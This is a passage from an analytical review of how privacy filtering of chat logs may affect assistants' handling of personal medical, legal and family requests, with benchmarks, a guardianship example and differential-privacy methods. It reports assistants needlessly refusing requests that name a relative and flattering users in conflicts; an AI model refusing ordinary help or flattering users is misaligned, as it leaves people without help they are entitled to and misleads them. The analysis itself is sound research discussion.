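By this standard, the deletion rates that seem plausible for whole topics aren't alarming. Even if a filter deleted every relationship conversation that contains a name, a large company could have millions left. But some narrower kinds of request, such as replies to court petitions, might disappear almost completely even though the filter deletes only a modest part of all legal conversations. For those requests, the experiments that removed nearly all of a kind of text are more relevant.

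The comparison still exaggerates the danger, because those experiments removed facts from pretraining, whereas a filter on prompts mainly removes practice. None of the experiments tested how well a model turns an account like Dana's into a court filing.

### Knowledge and manner of response

Filters seem to affect what a model knows more predictably than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic and harmful text had sometimes backfired. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but it was considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

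They hypothesize that precise facts come from a few documents, so a filter can remove them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything requires no particular fact. A model can pick up such a tendency from many sources, or from a few examples in the prompt. The supporting test used small models, but the hypothesis fits what other researchers have found.

In the *Pretrainer's Guide* experiments, models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language, but they were also the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. The models that recognised it best were trained on text from which the researchers had removed the pages that were least toxic.

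Developers can also teach a model how to respond to a subject separately from teaching it the facts. Rathi and Radford took models trained on data with medical text removed and fine-tuned them to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical phrases declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

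However, the filtered models' internal signals were less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease than for telling medicine from everything else. Training could teach such a model one manner for all medical questions more easily than a manner that varies with the illness. An assistant post-trained on few personal medical conversations might likewise sound careful about every medical question but respond no more urgently to a sudden loss of vision than to a mild rash. This is speculation, because the assistant would have learned the difference between the two in pretraining.

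The finding about recognition is probably the more worrying one for interpersonal requests. If Dana pastes in an angry message from Kevin and asks how to reply, the assistant has to judge whether he is threatening her or just exhausted, and a polite tone won't help if it gets that wrong. In the Pile, toxic documents were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain various kinds of personal information, although C4 showed no such pattern. If chat logs resemble the Pile, a filter that deletes conversations with names would remove quarrels more often than friendly exchanges, and the assistant would get less practice at telling a threat from a bad mood.

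## How assistants handle medical, legal and interpersonal requests

If privacy filters have left assistants with too little training on personal requests, their answers should show it. An assistant trained mostly on short, impersonal questions might overlook the details in Dana's prompt and give her a general article about guardianship. If she left out her state, it might not ask which one she lives in. An assistant trained on masked text might address her letter to [NAME], and one trained on few ordinary requests with private names might refuse to discuss her brother.

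Researchers have tested assistants for some of these weaknesses, mostly in medicine, and found several. These findings alone don't show that filtering is the cause, because each weakness could plausibly have another.

### Using the details people give

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents that help patients, and its evaluator can check each answer against the patient's record. Nearly all the answers passed for clinical helpfulness. The agents' main shortcoming was doing what the patient asked without considering the patient's medications, other illnesses or past care. This happened most with administrative requests, where the medical record seems irrelevant. For example, an agent might move an appointment without noticing that the patient's prescription will run out before the new date.

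A lack of practice with personal prompts could cause this, but general ability seems to matter more. The frontier agents gave advice based on the patient's own record several times more often than the other agents did, and there is no sign that their developers filter less.

Models can also adapt to details when a professional sets them out. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 queries from clinicians. Physicians wrote criteria for grading each answer, and *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria into eight kinds. The ten highest-scoring models overall did best on criteria about adapting to the patient's circumstances and the resources available, with a median pass rate of 79.7%. However, this result rests on very few criteria, since only 27 of the 2,331 across all the benchmarks in the study were of this kind.

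### Asking for the details people leave out

OpenAI's HealthBench, the predecessor of HealthBench Professional, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with laypeople and professionals. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that each scoring criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In one conversation, a user asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding. An answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 if it doesn't tell the user to call for emergency help.

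One of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, which means noticing that important details are missing and asking for them. But an answer can also earn points for not seeking unnecessary context, as in a case where a user describes a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen is falling.

Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a medical assistant, report that the assistant scored 0.68 on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. Even this assistant did worse on context (0.62) than on accuracy (0.73), a weakness the company has no reason to exaggerate.

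HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on it and dropped it from its ranking because their scores were so close. On HealthBench Professional, which has eight kinds of criteria, seven of the ten best models did worst on gathering information and asking for clarification. Pass rates ranged from 55.2% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to 74.2% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 66.1%.

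Consumer chatbots seem to ask few questions unless someone designs them to. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version that Google researchers had adjusted, through instructions and reinforcement learning, to ask about the user's situation. In the conversations that participants chose to share, the standard version asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies, while the adjusted one asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7%.

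Participants found the adjusted version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference when asked which version they would use next time. The adjusted version had a different screen layout, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so the ratings don't measure the value of the questions alone.

Newer models ask for clarification more often. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) took 2,000 single prompts from WildChat and had newer models answer them. The original ChatGPT replies went ahead without a needed clarification in 39.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. These figures cover every topic, and language models, including Sonnet itself, did the labelling. The figures also can't show how models handle names, because WildChat's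 creators had already removed many of them.

For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models. GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free ChatGPT users, asked for needed context more consistently than older models or the physicians who wrote answers.

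The physicians were writing single replies, though, which may have made them hesitate to ask a question instead of giving an answer. In a consulting room, they could ask and hear the answer within seconds.

A short prompt can also get a model to ask for missing information. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which documents a medical model, includes a prompt of about 70 words. It tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed and check the request for mistaken premises. All four models that the developers tried scored higher on HealthBench Professional with this prompt. Some of the gain may have come from checking premises rather than asking questions, and Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

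Still, if 70 words can improve a model's answers this way, the model already has much of the skill but doesn't use it by default. This doesn't rule out filtering as a cause, because filtered prompts enter during post-training, which sets many of a model's defaults. But filtering wouldn't obviously make models ask less. A model that learns from replies written after masking may ask for details too often, including ones the user has already given (see the section on redacted text).

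A simpler explanation is that developers have rewarded complete answers. A reply that only asks which state Dana lives in looks less helpful than four paragraphs on guardianship to someone who rates single replies without seeing how the conversation ends.

### Why simulated cases and real conversations differ

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of a diagnostic system in *Science*. The system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to choose which questions to ask a patient and which tests to order, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians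 47%.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found that ordinary people benefited far less from chatbots. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

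| | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots: their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

About 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, often for lack of information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though participants added more symptoms later in seven of those. At least another 30 points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answers after the model had named it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third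 were right, so participants had to pick out the right one themselves.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the study helps explain how an AI system can beat physicians on simulated cases while a chatbot can still fail a person with a headache. Microsoft's system was built to ask questions, while the chatbots mostly waited for information. The simulation could supply a finding on request, but a person has to understand the question, know the answer and think it worth typing. The measure of success also differed, because Microsoft's cases ended with a diagnosis, while Bean's participants had to recognise good advice and decide whether to call an ambulance.

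To test the effect of using simulations, Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones. The chatbots did better with the simulated users, and those results were only weakly related to the results with people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation didn't establish patient outcomes and that the company was planning a hospital study.

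Missing details can make an assistant much less accurate even when its training is not at fault. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a mid-sized Qwen3 model on exam-style patient cases without letting it ask questions. The model answered 86% correctly with the full patient information and 58% with limited information. Training on personal prompts cannot give a model information about a symptom the patient never mentions, though it might teach the model to ask.

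A well-designed assistant can draw out some of these details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that guided people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians judged the structured agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's situation. They rated all three about equally high on medical safety.

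### Long and general answers

If privacy filtering deletes prompts, the weakness we would most expect is generic answers, because the remaining prompts tend to be short and general. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compares models with physicians who answered real patients' questions over several messages. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A judging model rated 41.2% of GPT-5's answers fully correct, 47.5% partly correct and 11.3% wrong. Longer answers were not generally better.

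Long answers are often generic. If a user asks about guardianship and the assistant doesn't know which state she lives in, it can ask her, or it can describe how guardianship works in most states. The general description is longer, and she has to find the part that applies to her.

Potts and Sudhof found that this problem has grown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they wanted in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% for the original ChatGPT replies to the same prompts. One of the smaller studies by Sayres and colleagues suggests a reason. Participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, even though they scanned long answers instead of reading them and mostly ignored the questions inside, which one man thought were rhetorical. If a developer trained an assistant on such opinions, it would learn to give long answers whether or not the developer had filtered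 any prompts.

It's also unclear how much answers to real users have improved. OpenAI reports that its automatic monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer health responses after two months of changes in 2026. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which analyses 15,555 health conversations from four countries in the Global South, found no improvement in safety as ChatGPT's models were upgraded. Both results may be right, since an answer can contain no false statements and still not tell someone who needs hospital care to get it.

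### Placeholders and refusals

Placeholders in an assistant's replies are the most specific sign that its training data was masked. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, a model trained on masked medical conversations left placeholders in more than a third of the replies that needed personal details. Nobody appears to have counted how often current commercial assistants do this.

Simply counting the placeholders in an assistant's replies would be misleading, because a placeholder is often correct. If someone asks for a letter to a landlord and gives no names, the assistant should write something like "Dear [landlord's name]". Public web pages contain many templates like this, so a model could learn to write placeholders without seeing any masked prompts. A placeholder is better evidence of masking when it stands for something the user has already supplied. If Dana asks for a letter to her brother,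 says he is called Kevin, and gets one that begins "Dear [NAME]", masked training data is a likely cause.

Refusal training is an obvious alternative explanation for needless refusals. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when the information exists online. This training is aimed at requests like "Where does Kevin Whitlock live now?" Dana is instead supplying information about Kevin so that the assistant can help her write to him, but a model that learned the rule too crudely might refuse her request too.

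Filtering could make this worse. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 training examples in which the model refuses to reveal something about a named private person, and users' prompts provide another 9,000 in which it helps someone who mentions a relative by name. Refusals then make up 10% of the examples that name a private person. If a filter deletes all 9,000 user prompts, refusals make up 100%. A large model would probably still use the rest of the wording to distinguish the two situations, but refusal training and filtering could do more harm together than either would alone.

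Existing tests of needless refusal don't quite measure whether naming a relative makes a model refuse an ordinary request for help. XSTest, a widely used one, includes harmless questions that only sound like invasions of privacy, such as questions about public figures and fictional characters. These questions ask the model for information about somebody, as prohibited requests do. A better test would give the model ordinary requests for help with a relative, with and without the relative's name, and count the refusals in each case. No such results appear to have been published for 2026 models.

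### Personal conflicts

The tests provide the least evidence about interpersonal requests, which are the most exposed to filtering. Sayres and colleagues excluded mental health questions from their trial. *InclusionMed* examined 388 medical benchmarks, but none of those it ranked mainly tests help for patients and the public.

The nearest substitute is psychiatry, since WildChat conversations about emotions and mental health contained names almost as often as those about relationships. Psychiatry had the lowest median score of the six specialties that *InclusionMed* compared on HealthBench Professional, which is what the filtering explanation would predict. These are some of the scores:

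| Model | Psychiatry | Internal medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.4 | 60.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 23.0 | 41.4 |

The individual scores don't support that explanation very well. GPT-6 Astra did better in psychiatry than in internal medicine, although OpenAI documents its filtering more fully than its competitors do. The two Claude models differ by 19 points in psychiatry, even though Anthropic presumably treats their data similarly. The psychiatry questions were few and came from clinicians, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would answer Dana.

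In personal conflicts, people who study assistants worry more about excessive agreement, or sycophancy. Potts and Sudhof cite a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues whose title summarizes the finding: "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". If an assistant assures Dana that Kevin is entirely in the wrong, she may feel better but become less willing to make peace with him.

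Flattery in AI assistants can have causes other than privacy filtering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because users can prefer answers that agree with them.

Filtering might leave a model with little practice at noticing when the other person's message is more reasonable than the user's description of it. If a filter deletes the prompts into which users paste the other person's messages, most of the quarrels left in training will include only the user's side.

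### Legal problems and cues about who is asking

There is even less evidence about legal advice for people with their own legal problems. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, which tested whether a model's answers depend on who is asking. The researchers added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medicine, law and three other subjects. Each called for a yes, a no or a salary figure, and the right answer didn't depend on the user's identity. For the medical questions, for instance, a doctor had confirmed that the need to seek care was the same for everyone.

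Llama 3 and Qwen3 nevertheless answered differently depending on who had written the earlier conversation. Llama 3 gave significantly different answers to Black and white users on a little under half of the medical questions, and it was more likely to tell Black users to seek medical attention. Both models' answers to legal questions also varied with the user's ethnicity and gender.

These figures overstate the problem. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence can change the answer. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Averaged over all the medical or legal questions, the shifts seem to be a percentage point or two at most. The earlier conversations also differed in subject, so the models may have reacted to what people talked about as well as to how they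 wrote.

Even so, the experiment raises a concern about leaving personal information in training prompts. If models treat people differently because of who they seem to be, training the models on prompts with fewer clues to identity might make them fairer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They added a statement such as "I am Muslim" or "I am a senior citizen" to general questions and measured how much three models' accuracy varied across 18 identities. On one test of factual questions, Llama 3.3's accuracy varied by up to 3.8 points. A probe of the model's internal signals could distinguish true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, so the model seemed to have the same knowledge each time but express it differently.

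The researchers then built a tool that works like a careful privacy filter. It finds each statement about identity, uses a language model to check whether the answer depends on it, and removes it if not. This reduced the variation by 77% on average. Instructing the models to ignore identity worked less reliably, and on a safety test it increased the variation. But the original variation was mostly small. For a typical identity, Llama 3.3's accuracy on the factual questions deviated from its average by about 0.9 percentage points without the tool and 0.15 with it.

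Zhang and colleagues removed these cues when the model was answering, and removing them during training could have quite different effects. A model trained on prompts without ages or sexes has fewer chances to learn in post-training to answer women and men differently, both when it shouldn't and when it should. A patient's sex may be irrelevant to a sprained ankle but matters a great deal for abdominal pain, and a model can only learn that distinction from examples that include the patient's sex.

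A filter for names would also leave most of the cues that Kearney and colleagues studied, because people reveal who they are through their vocabulary, spelling and choice of subject. Masking "Dana Whitlock" hides a name that suggests a woman but doesn't change the way she writes. Ordinary privacy filtering therefore probably improves fairness only slightly. Generalising or removing ages would remove more identity cues but would harm medical answers more.

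### Telling filtering apart from other causes

Each explanation makes a different prediction about where an assistant should do worst, and about what should happen when a user writes "my brother Kevin" instead of "my brother":

| Explanation | Where answers should be worst | Effect of adding the name |
|---|---|---|
| A filter deleted prompts with names | Family conflicts, legal letters and forms | Worse answers |
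| A filter masked names | Letters and forms | More placeholders, or confusion between relatives |
| Developers trained models to protect private information | Requests to find out about a person | More refusals |
| Developers fear liability | Medicine and law | Little change |
| Raters reward agreement | Conflicts, and any work or opinion the user wants praised | Little change |
| Users leave details out | Long, complicated problems | Little change |

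An outsider could test most of this by writing several hundred requests like Dana's in two versions, one that names everybody and one that says "my brother" and "our mother". The versions should otherwise be identical, and a good answer would be equally good for both. If assistants do just as well with the names as without them, deletion probably hasn't harmed this skill much. The test should use many different names, since "Kevin" also suggests a sex and perhaps an ethnic group, which might change the answers.

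If names did make answers worse, the kind of error would help identify the cause. Refusals would suggest privacy training, though filtering might have made that training cruder. If the assistant agreed to help but mixed up the relatives, lack of practice would be the better explanation. A weak model might also mix them up because it handles long prompts badly, so the comparison should include equally long impersonal prompts, such as ones about a repair with several labelled parts.

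Researchers can check whether users' omissions cause a model's poor responses by supplying the missing details. Bean and colleagues did something similar when they gave models the whole scenario, and the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. If responses improve with the added details, that shows the model can use the facts, but not that it learned in training to ask for them. Researchers could test that by removing one crucial detail from each request and checking whether the model asks for it.

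Caution caused by fear of liability should appear even when a question contains nothing personal. If an assistant urges people to see a lawyer as often when they ask how guardianship works as when they describe their own case, a privacy filter is unlikely to be the cause. A similar comparison can help explain why an assistant agrees with users. Raters who like to be agreed with would reward both praise for a weak business plan and support in a quarrel, whereas a filter should affect responses about the quarrel more.

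Comparisons between companies are less informative. Anthropic may not have trained Claude on any user chats, in which case Claude saw none of the personal prompts in them, as if a filter had removed them all. Different companies' assistants also differ in many other ways that could explain a gap between them. Even two Claude models, both from the same company, differ by 19 points in psychiatry.

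## Substitutes for real personal prompts

Instead of filtering real prompts, a developer could train on substitutes that teach the same skills without exposing anybody. A good substitute for Dana's prompt would protect her and Kevin while still giving the model practice with long, unusual cases. Several substitutes offer reasonable protection, but far fewer keep the unusual cases.

### Invented prompts with a limit on what they reveal

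The most fully tested proposal comes from Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. To protect users' prompts from the annotators who read them and from models that might memorise them, they train one model to imitate users, then show the annotators and the assistant only the prompts that this model invents.

The protection comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. Take two collections of prompts that are identical except that one includes Dana's. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

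Pr[M(with Dana) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(without Dana) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two collections swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, here 5 in 10 million. Yu and colleagues' main result has ε = 5.98, and e^5.98 is about 395. If someone starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Dana's prompt was in the data, the invented prompts could in the worst case raise that to about 80%.

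In a test, private training protected personal details much better than its worst case would suggest. Yu and colleagues planted prompts with fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data. When given the words that came before these details, the model reproduced those planted ten times or more after ordinary training, but none after private training.

The limit applies per prompt rather than per person. The guaranteed ε grows in proportion to the number of prompts a person writes, so if Dana asks about her case ten times, the guarantee covering all ten is far weaker.

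### From 180,000 real prompts to a million invented ones

Yu and colleagues used private training to fine-tune LLaMA 13B, an openly available model, to write prompts like 180,000 real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters, usually more if the model predicts it badly. Private training limits how much each example can contribute to the change and adds random noise to the total. The researchers then had the model write a million prompts. Once training is private, a developer can generate any number of prompts without weakening the privacy guarantee.

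The invented prompts didn't have quite the same mix of topics as the real ones, so Yu and colleagues corrected it:

1. They sorted the million invented prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning.
2. They matched each real prompt to the nearest cluster and counted the matches.
3. They added random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of 10.
4. They drew invented prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

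This correction used very little of the privacy allowance, raising ε from 5.94 to 5.98.

GPT-3.5 wrote answers to the prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers to 800 real prompts with those of a baseline model trained on FLAN, a collection of exercises from language research.

| Training prompts | Number | Wins against baseline |
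|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary training | 180,000 | 68.9% |
| Real, private training | 180,000 | 60.7% |
| Invented, mix not corrected (ε = 5.94) | 180,000 | 62.7% |
| Invented, mix corrected (ε = 5.98) | 180,000 | 67.8% |
| Invented, mix corrected (ε = 5.98) | 300,000 | 68.1% |

Yu and colleagues report that correcting the mix gave a relative improvement of 8.6%, but that figure comes from comparing 300,000 corrected prompts with 180,000 uncorrected ones. With equal numbers of prompts, the improvement is 8.1%. Either way, the invented prompts did almost as well as the real ones. Results were also similar with reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

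### The real prompts had already lost the personal ones

This comparison can't show whether the method preserves personal requests, because Yu and colleagues had removed most of them beforehand. They began with about 780,000 opening messages from English conversations. Dropping every message that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as inappropriate, or in which Zheng and colleagues had replaced a real person's name with a label, left about 500,000. They then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and two oddly common templates about the chemical industry, which reduced the total to around 200,000.

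The second step removed 280,000 messages, or 36%. Yu and colleagues don't say how many of those contained names, but this step would have removed a message that named the user's brother. The test prompts came from the same cleaned pool, so a model that couldn't write to a named person would not have lost points. Even if four such requests had slipped through, they would make up only half a percent of the test.

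Cleaning can also leave a lot of personal information behind. Yu and colleagues examined 12,472 prompts from a smaller dataset, Chatbot Arena Conversations, whose creators had tried to remove every conversation with personal information. GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text as sensitive. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the share of correct flags ranged from 21% for full names to 41% for job titles, and many of the incorrect flags concerned fictional characters or public figures. Those rates still imply more than a thousand sensitive details. In one prompt, the user had apparently supplied a medical report and asked for the date of service and the provider's name.

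### Rare requests can disappear in the noise

With 180,000 real prompts and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 180 matches. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 changes that count by about 6%, which hardly matters. But if only 15 people asked for help with a contested guardianship, the noisy count would fall between 5 and 25 about two-thirds of the time. In about 7% of cases it would be zero or less, and the developer would draw no prompts from that cluster. An empty cluster has the same 7% chance of a noisy count of 15 or more, so it is hard to distinguish 15 real requests from none.

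The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so rare topics don't shrink on average, but some get twice their proper share and others get nothing. A larger log also helps, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. A company with 100 times as many prompts would have 1,500 in the guardianship cluster, and an error of 10 would be trivial.

The clusters consist of invented prompts, a more serious weakness that a larger log doesn't necessarily fix. If the generator never writes about contested guardianships, there is no cluster for them. Dana's prompt would then count towards the nearest cluster, perhaps general questions about family law, and the developer would draw more of those questions. Yu and colleagues found no coherent subject in the clusters with the fewest matches, and one of the published examples is just two hash signs. This suggests that these clusters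 were mostly junk and that many rare subjects had no cluster of their own.

Using more clusters doesn't solve this either. It improved the match between real and invented prompts at first, but the match then levelled off or got worse, probably because each cluster's count was smaller and the noise affected it more.

### Private training costs small groups most

Whether the generator writes about rare subjects depends on what it learns from a few examples under private training. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Compared with ordinary training, private training reduced the share of 8s it recognised from 97% to 77%, but the share of 2s only from 99% to 98%.

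Early in training the model was bad at 8s, so their gradients were at least four times as large as those of the common digits. The cap on gradient size therefore reduced the influence of the 8s most. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily mask their effect. With the cap but no noise, the model recognised 93% of 8s.

Long prompts have a similar problem. The errors on all the words in a prompt add up, so a long prompt tends to have more influence on the model and to lose more of that influence to the cap. Yu and colleagues found that a low cap made their generator write shorter prompts, while a high cap required more noise, so they chose a value in between.

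Later studies differ on how general the effect on small groups is. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that private training lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for an underrepresented class and by 7 for the others, but that minorities didn't always lose more accuracy on two other datasets. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey, the gap is smaller with PATE, a different method of private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes an objection by de Oliveira and colleagues, who think the gap arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training.

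Yu and colleagues chose new settings for private training by picking those that best reproduced the overall distribution of words in the real prompts. Settings chosen this way may suit common requests but not rare ones. However, a large language model has already learned what a guardianship dispute is, so it needs to learn less from each example than a digit recogniser does.

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tested language models on more personal material. They fine-tuned five models on posts from mental health forums and on verbal autopsies, which are interviews about how someone died. They then had the models write similar texts. These are the average lengths in tokens:

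| | Original texts | Invented, no privacy limit | Invented, ε = 5 | Invented, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal autopsies | 180 | 177–203 | 65–118 | 31–105 |
| Mental health posts | 142 | 144–164 | 65–109 | 62–86 |

At roughly the privacy level that Yu and colleagues used, the invented autopsies were 42% to 65% shorter than those from the same models without a privacy limit. A classifier trained on the shortened autopsies still identified the cause of death almost as well as one trained on the originals (about 85% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 90%), because the cause is given explicitly in nearly every text. A developer who checked only the topics of its invented prompts could likewise fail to notice that everything else people had said was lost.

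Çano and Habernal had at most about 14,000 training texts for each collection, and private training works better with more data. Yu and colleagues found that a larger model wrote more realistic prompts. A company with a very large log of prompts and a current model would probably lose less detail than either study suggests.

### Unusual people also get less protection

In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from synthetic texts whether a particular record had been among the originals. They used hospital summaries, posts about drug side effects, financial news and European legislation. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attacks on the most atypical records scored about 0.8 on three of the four collections when the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy. With differential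 privacy, they scored no more than 0.65.

Private training reduced the risk for everyone, but it removed less of the risk for atypical records than for random ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining risk. Sun and colleagues couldn't predict these records from their length, rarity or other features, and the records changed with the generation method, so a developer can't simply remove the risky prompts first. The scores somewhat overstate the risk because the researchers tried 32 similarity measures and reported whichever worked best.

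*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reports the same pattern for images, where the groups that a model recognised worst also tended to have the weakest privacy guarantees. If this carries over to prompts, someone with an unusual family dispute would get both weaker privacy protection and a less capable assistant than other users.

Gao and Yang's (2026) successor to Yu and colleagues' method, described in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't imitate private prompts. It learns from private data only which kinds of answer people prefer, then applies those preferences to answers to public prompts. With ε = 2, a model trained this way won 56% of comparisons on a standard test, while one trained on the real data won 37%. But an assistant gets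 no training on requests like Dana's unless the public prompts include them. The method also groups people by their preferences and discards groups that are too small, so unusual preferences may be lost too.

### Surrogate names and careful rewriting

A developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping real prompts and replacing the names, because every unusual case then stays in the data at full length. Surrogates did less harm than labels or deletion in most of the earlier experiments, although replacing one state with another can teach the model the wrong law.

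The privacy protection is weaker because it depends on finding every personal detail. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 missed some of the personal information in more than 20% of documents. They also point out that harmless-looking text can identify someone to a reader who already knows part of the story. For example, Kevin would recognise his sister's account even if the names were changed.

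Rewriting the whole prompt gives a developer more control. For example, a language model could turn Dana's prompt into this:

> I'm in my forties, live in Ohio and found out this year that I have multiple sclerosis. My brother has asked the court to make him our mother's guardian instead of me, and I have three weeks to respond. Can you help me write to him first? I don't want to lose him over this.

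This version keeps the state, the illness, the deadline and the wish to stay on good terms, which are the details an answer depends on. It drops the names, address, exact dates and case number. Kevin might still recognise it, but few other people would.

Developers already rewrite training prompts for reasons other than privacy. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) includes instructions for making prompts clearer, which tell a model to preserve all the background and then write a new answer. A version designed for privacy would preserve only the relevant background. Writing a new answer would also prevent mismatches, such as a question about Arizona paired with an answer about Ohio. However, the same instructions also require formal, concise English. An assistant trained only on such prompts would get little practice with the rambling messages that frightened people send.

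The difficult part is deciding which details are relevant. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that might help, though it was designed to detect discrimination. A grader removes demographic details from a prompt, keeps whatever the task needs, gets a new response and checks whether the advice has changed in substance. A developer could remove each detail from Dana's prompt in turn and keep those whose removal changes the advice. This would sometimes keep the wrong details, because a biased model might change its advice for a detail that shouldn't matter.

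Zhou and colleagues' search for the least revealing prompt works on a similar principle, as does the identity-removal tool described in the previous section. All three projects applied the idea to the answers of already trained models, and none measured whether an assistant learns as much from rewritten prompts as from the originals.

### Conversations written by doctors and lawyers

Experts can write the kinds of cases that a privacy filter removes. A family lawyer could invent 50 guardianship disputes, with names, deadlines and uncooperative relatives, and write a good reply to each. The privacy risk is very low as long as the lawyer doesn't borrow details from real clients. Unlike a private generator, a lawyer doesn't need many examples of a rare problem to write about it.

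The evidence that substitutes would work is indirect. In the Tulu 3 experiments, examples that developers wrote or chose to teach a particular skill had clearer effects than general chats. HealthBench's thousands of conversations show roughly how large such a project can get, although OpenAI uses them for testing, not training.

Experts may write prompts that are too complete, because they know which facts matter. Bean and colleagues found that real users often leave some of those facts out at first. An assistant training on complete accounts would rarely need to ask a question. For legal prompts, it would be better for a layperson to play the client and a lawyer to write only the replies.

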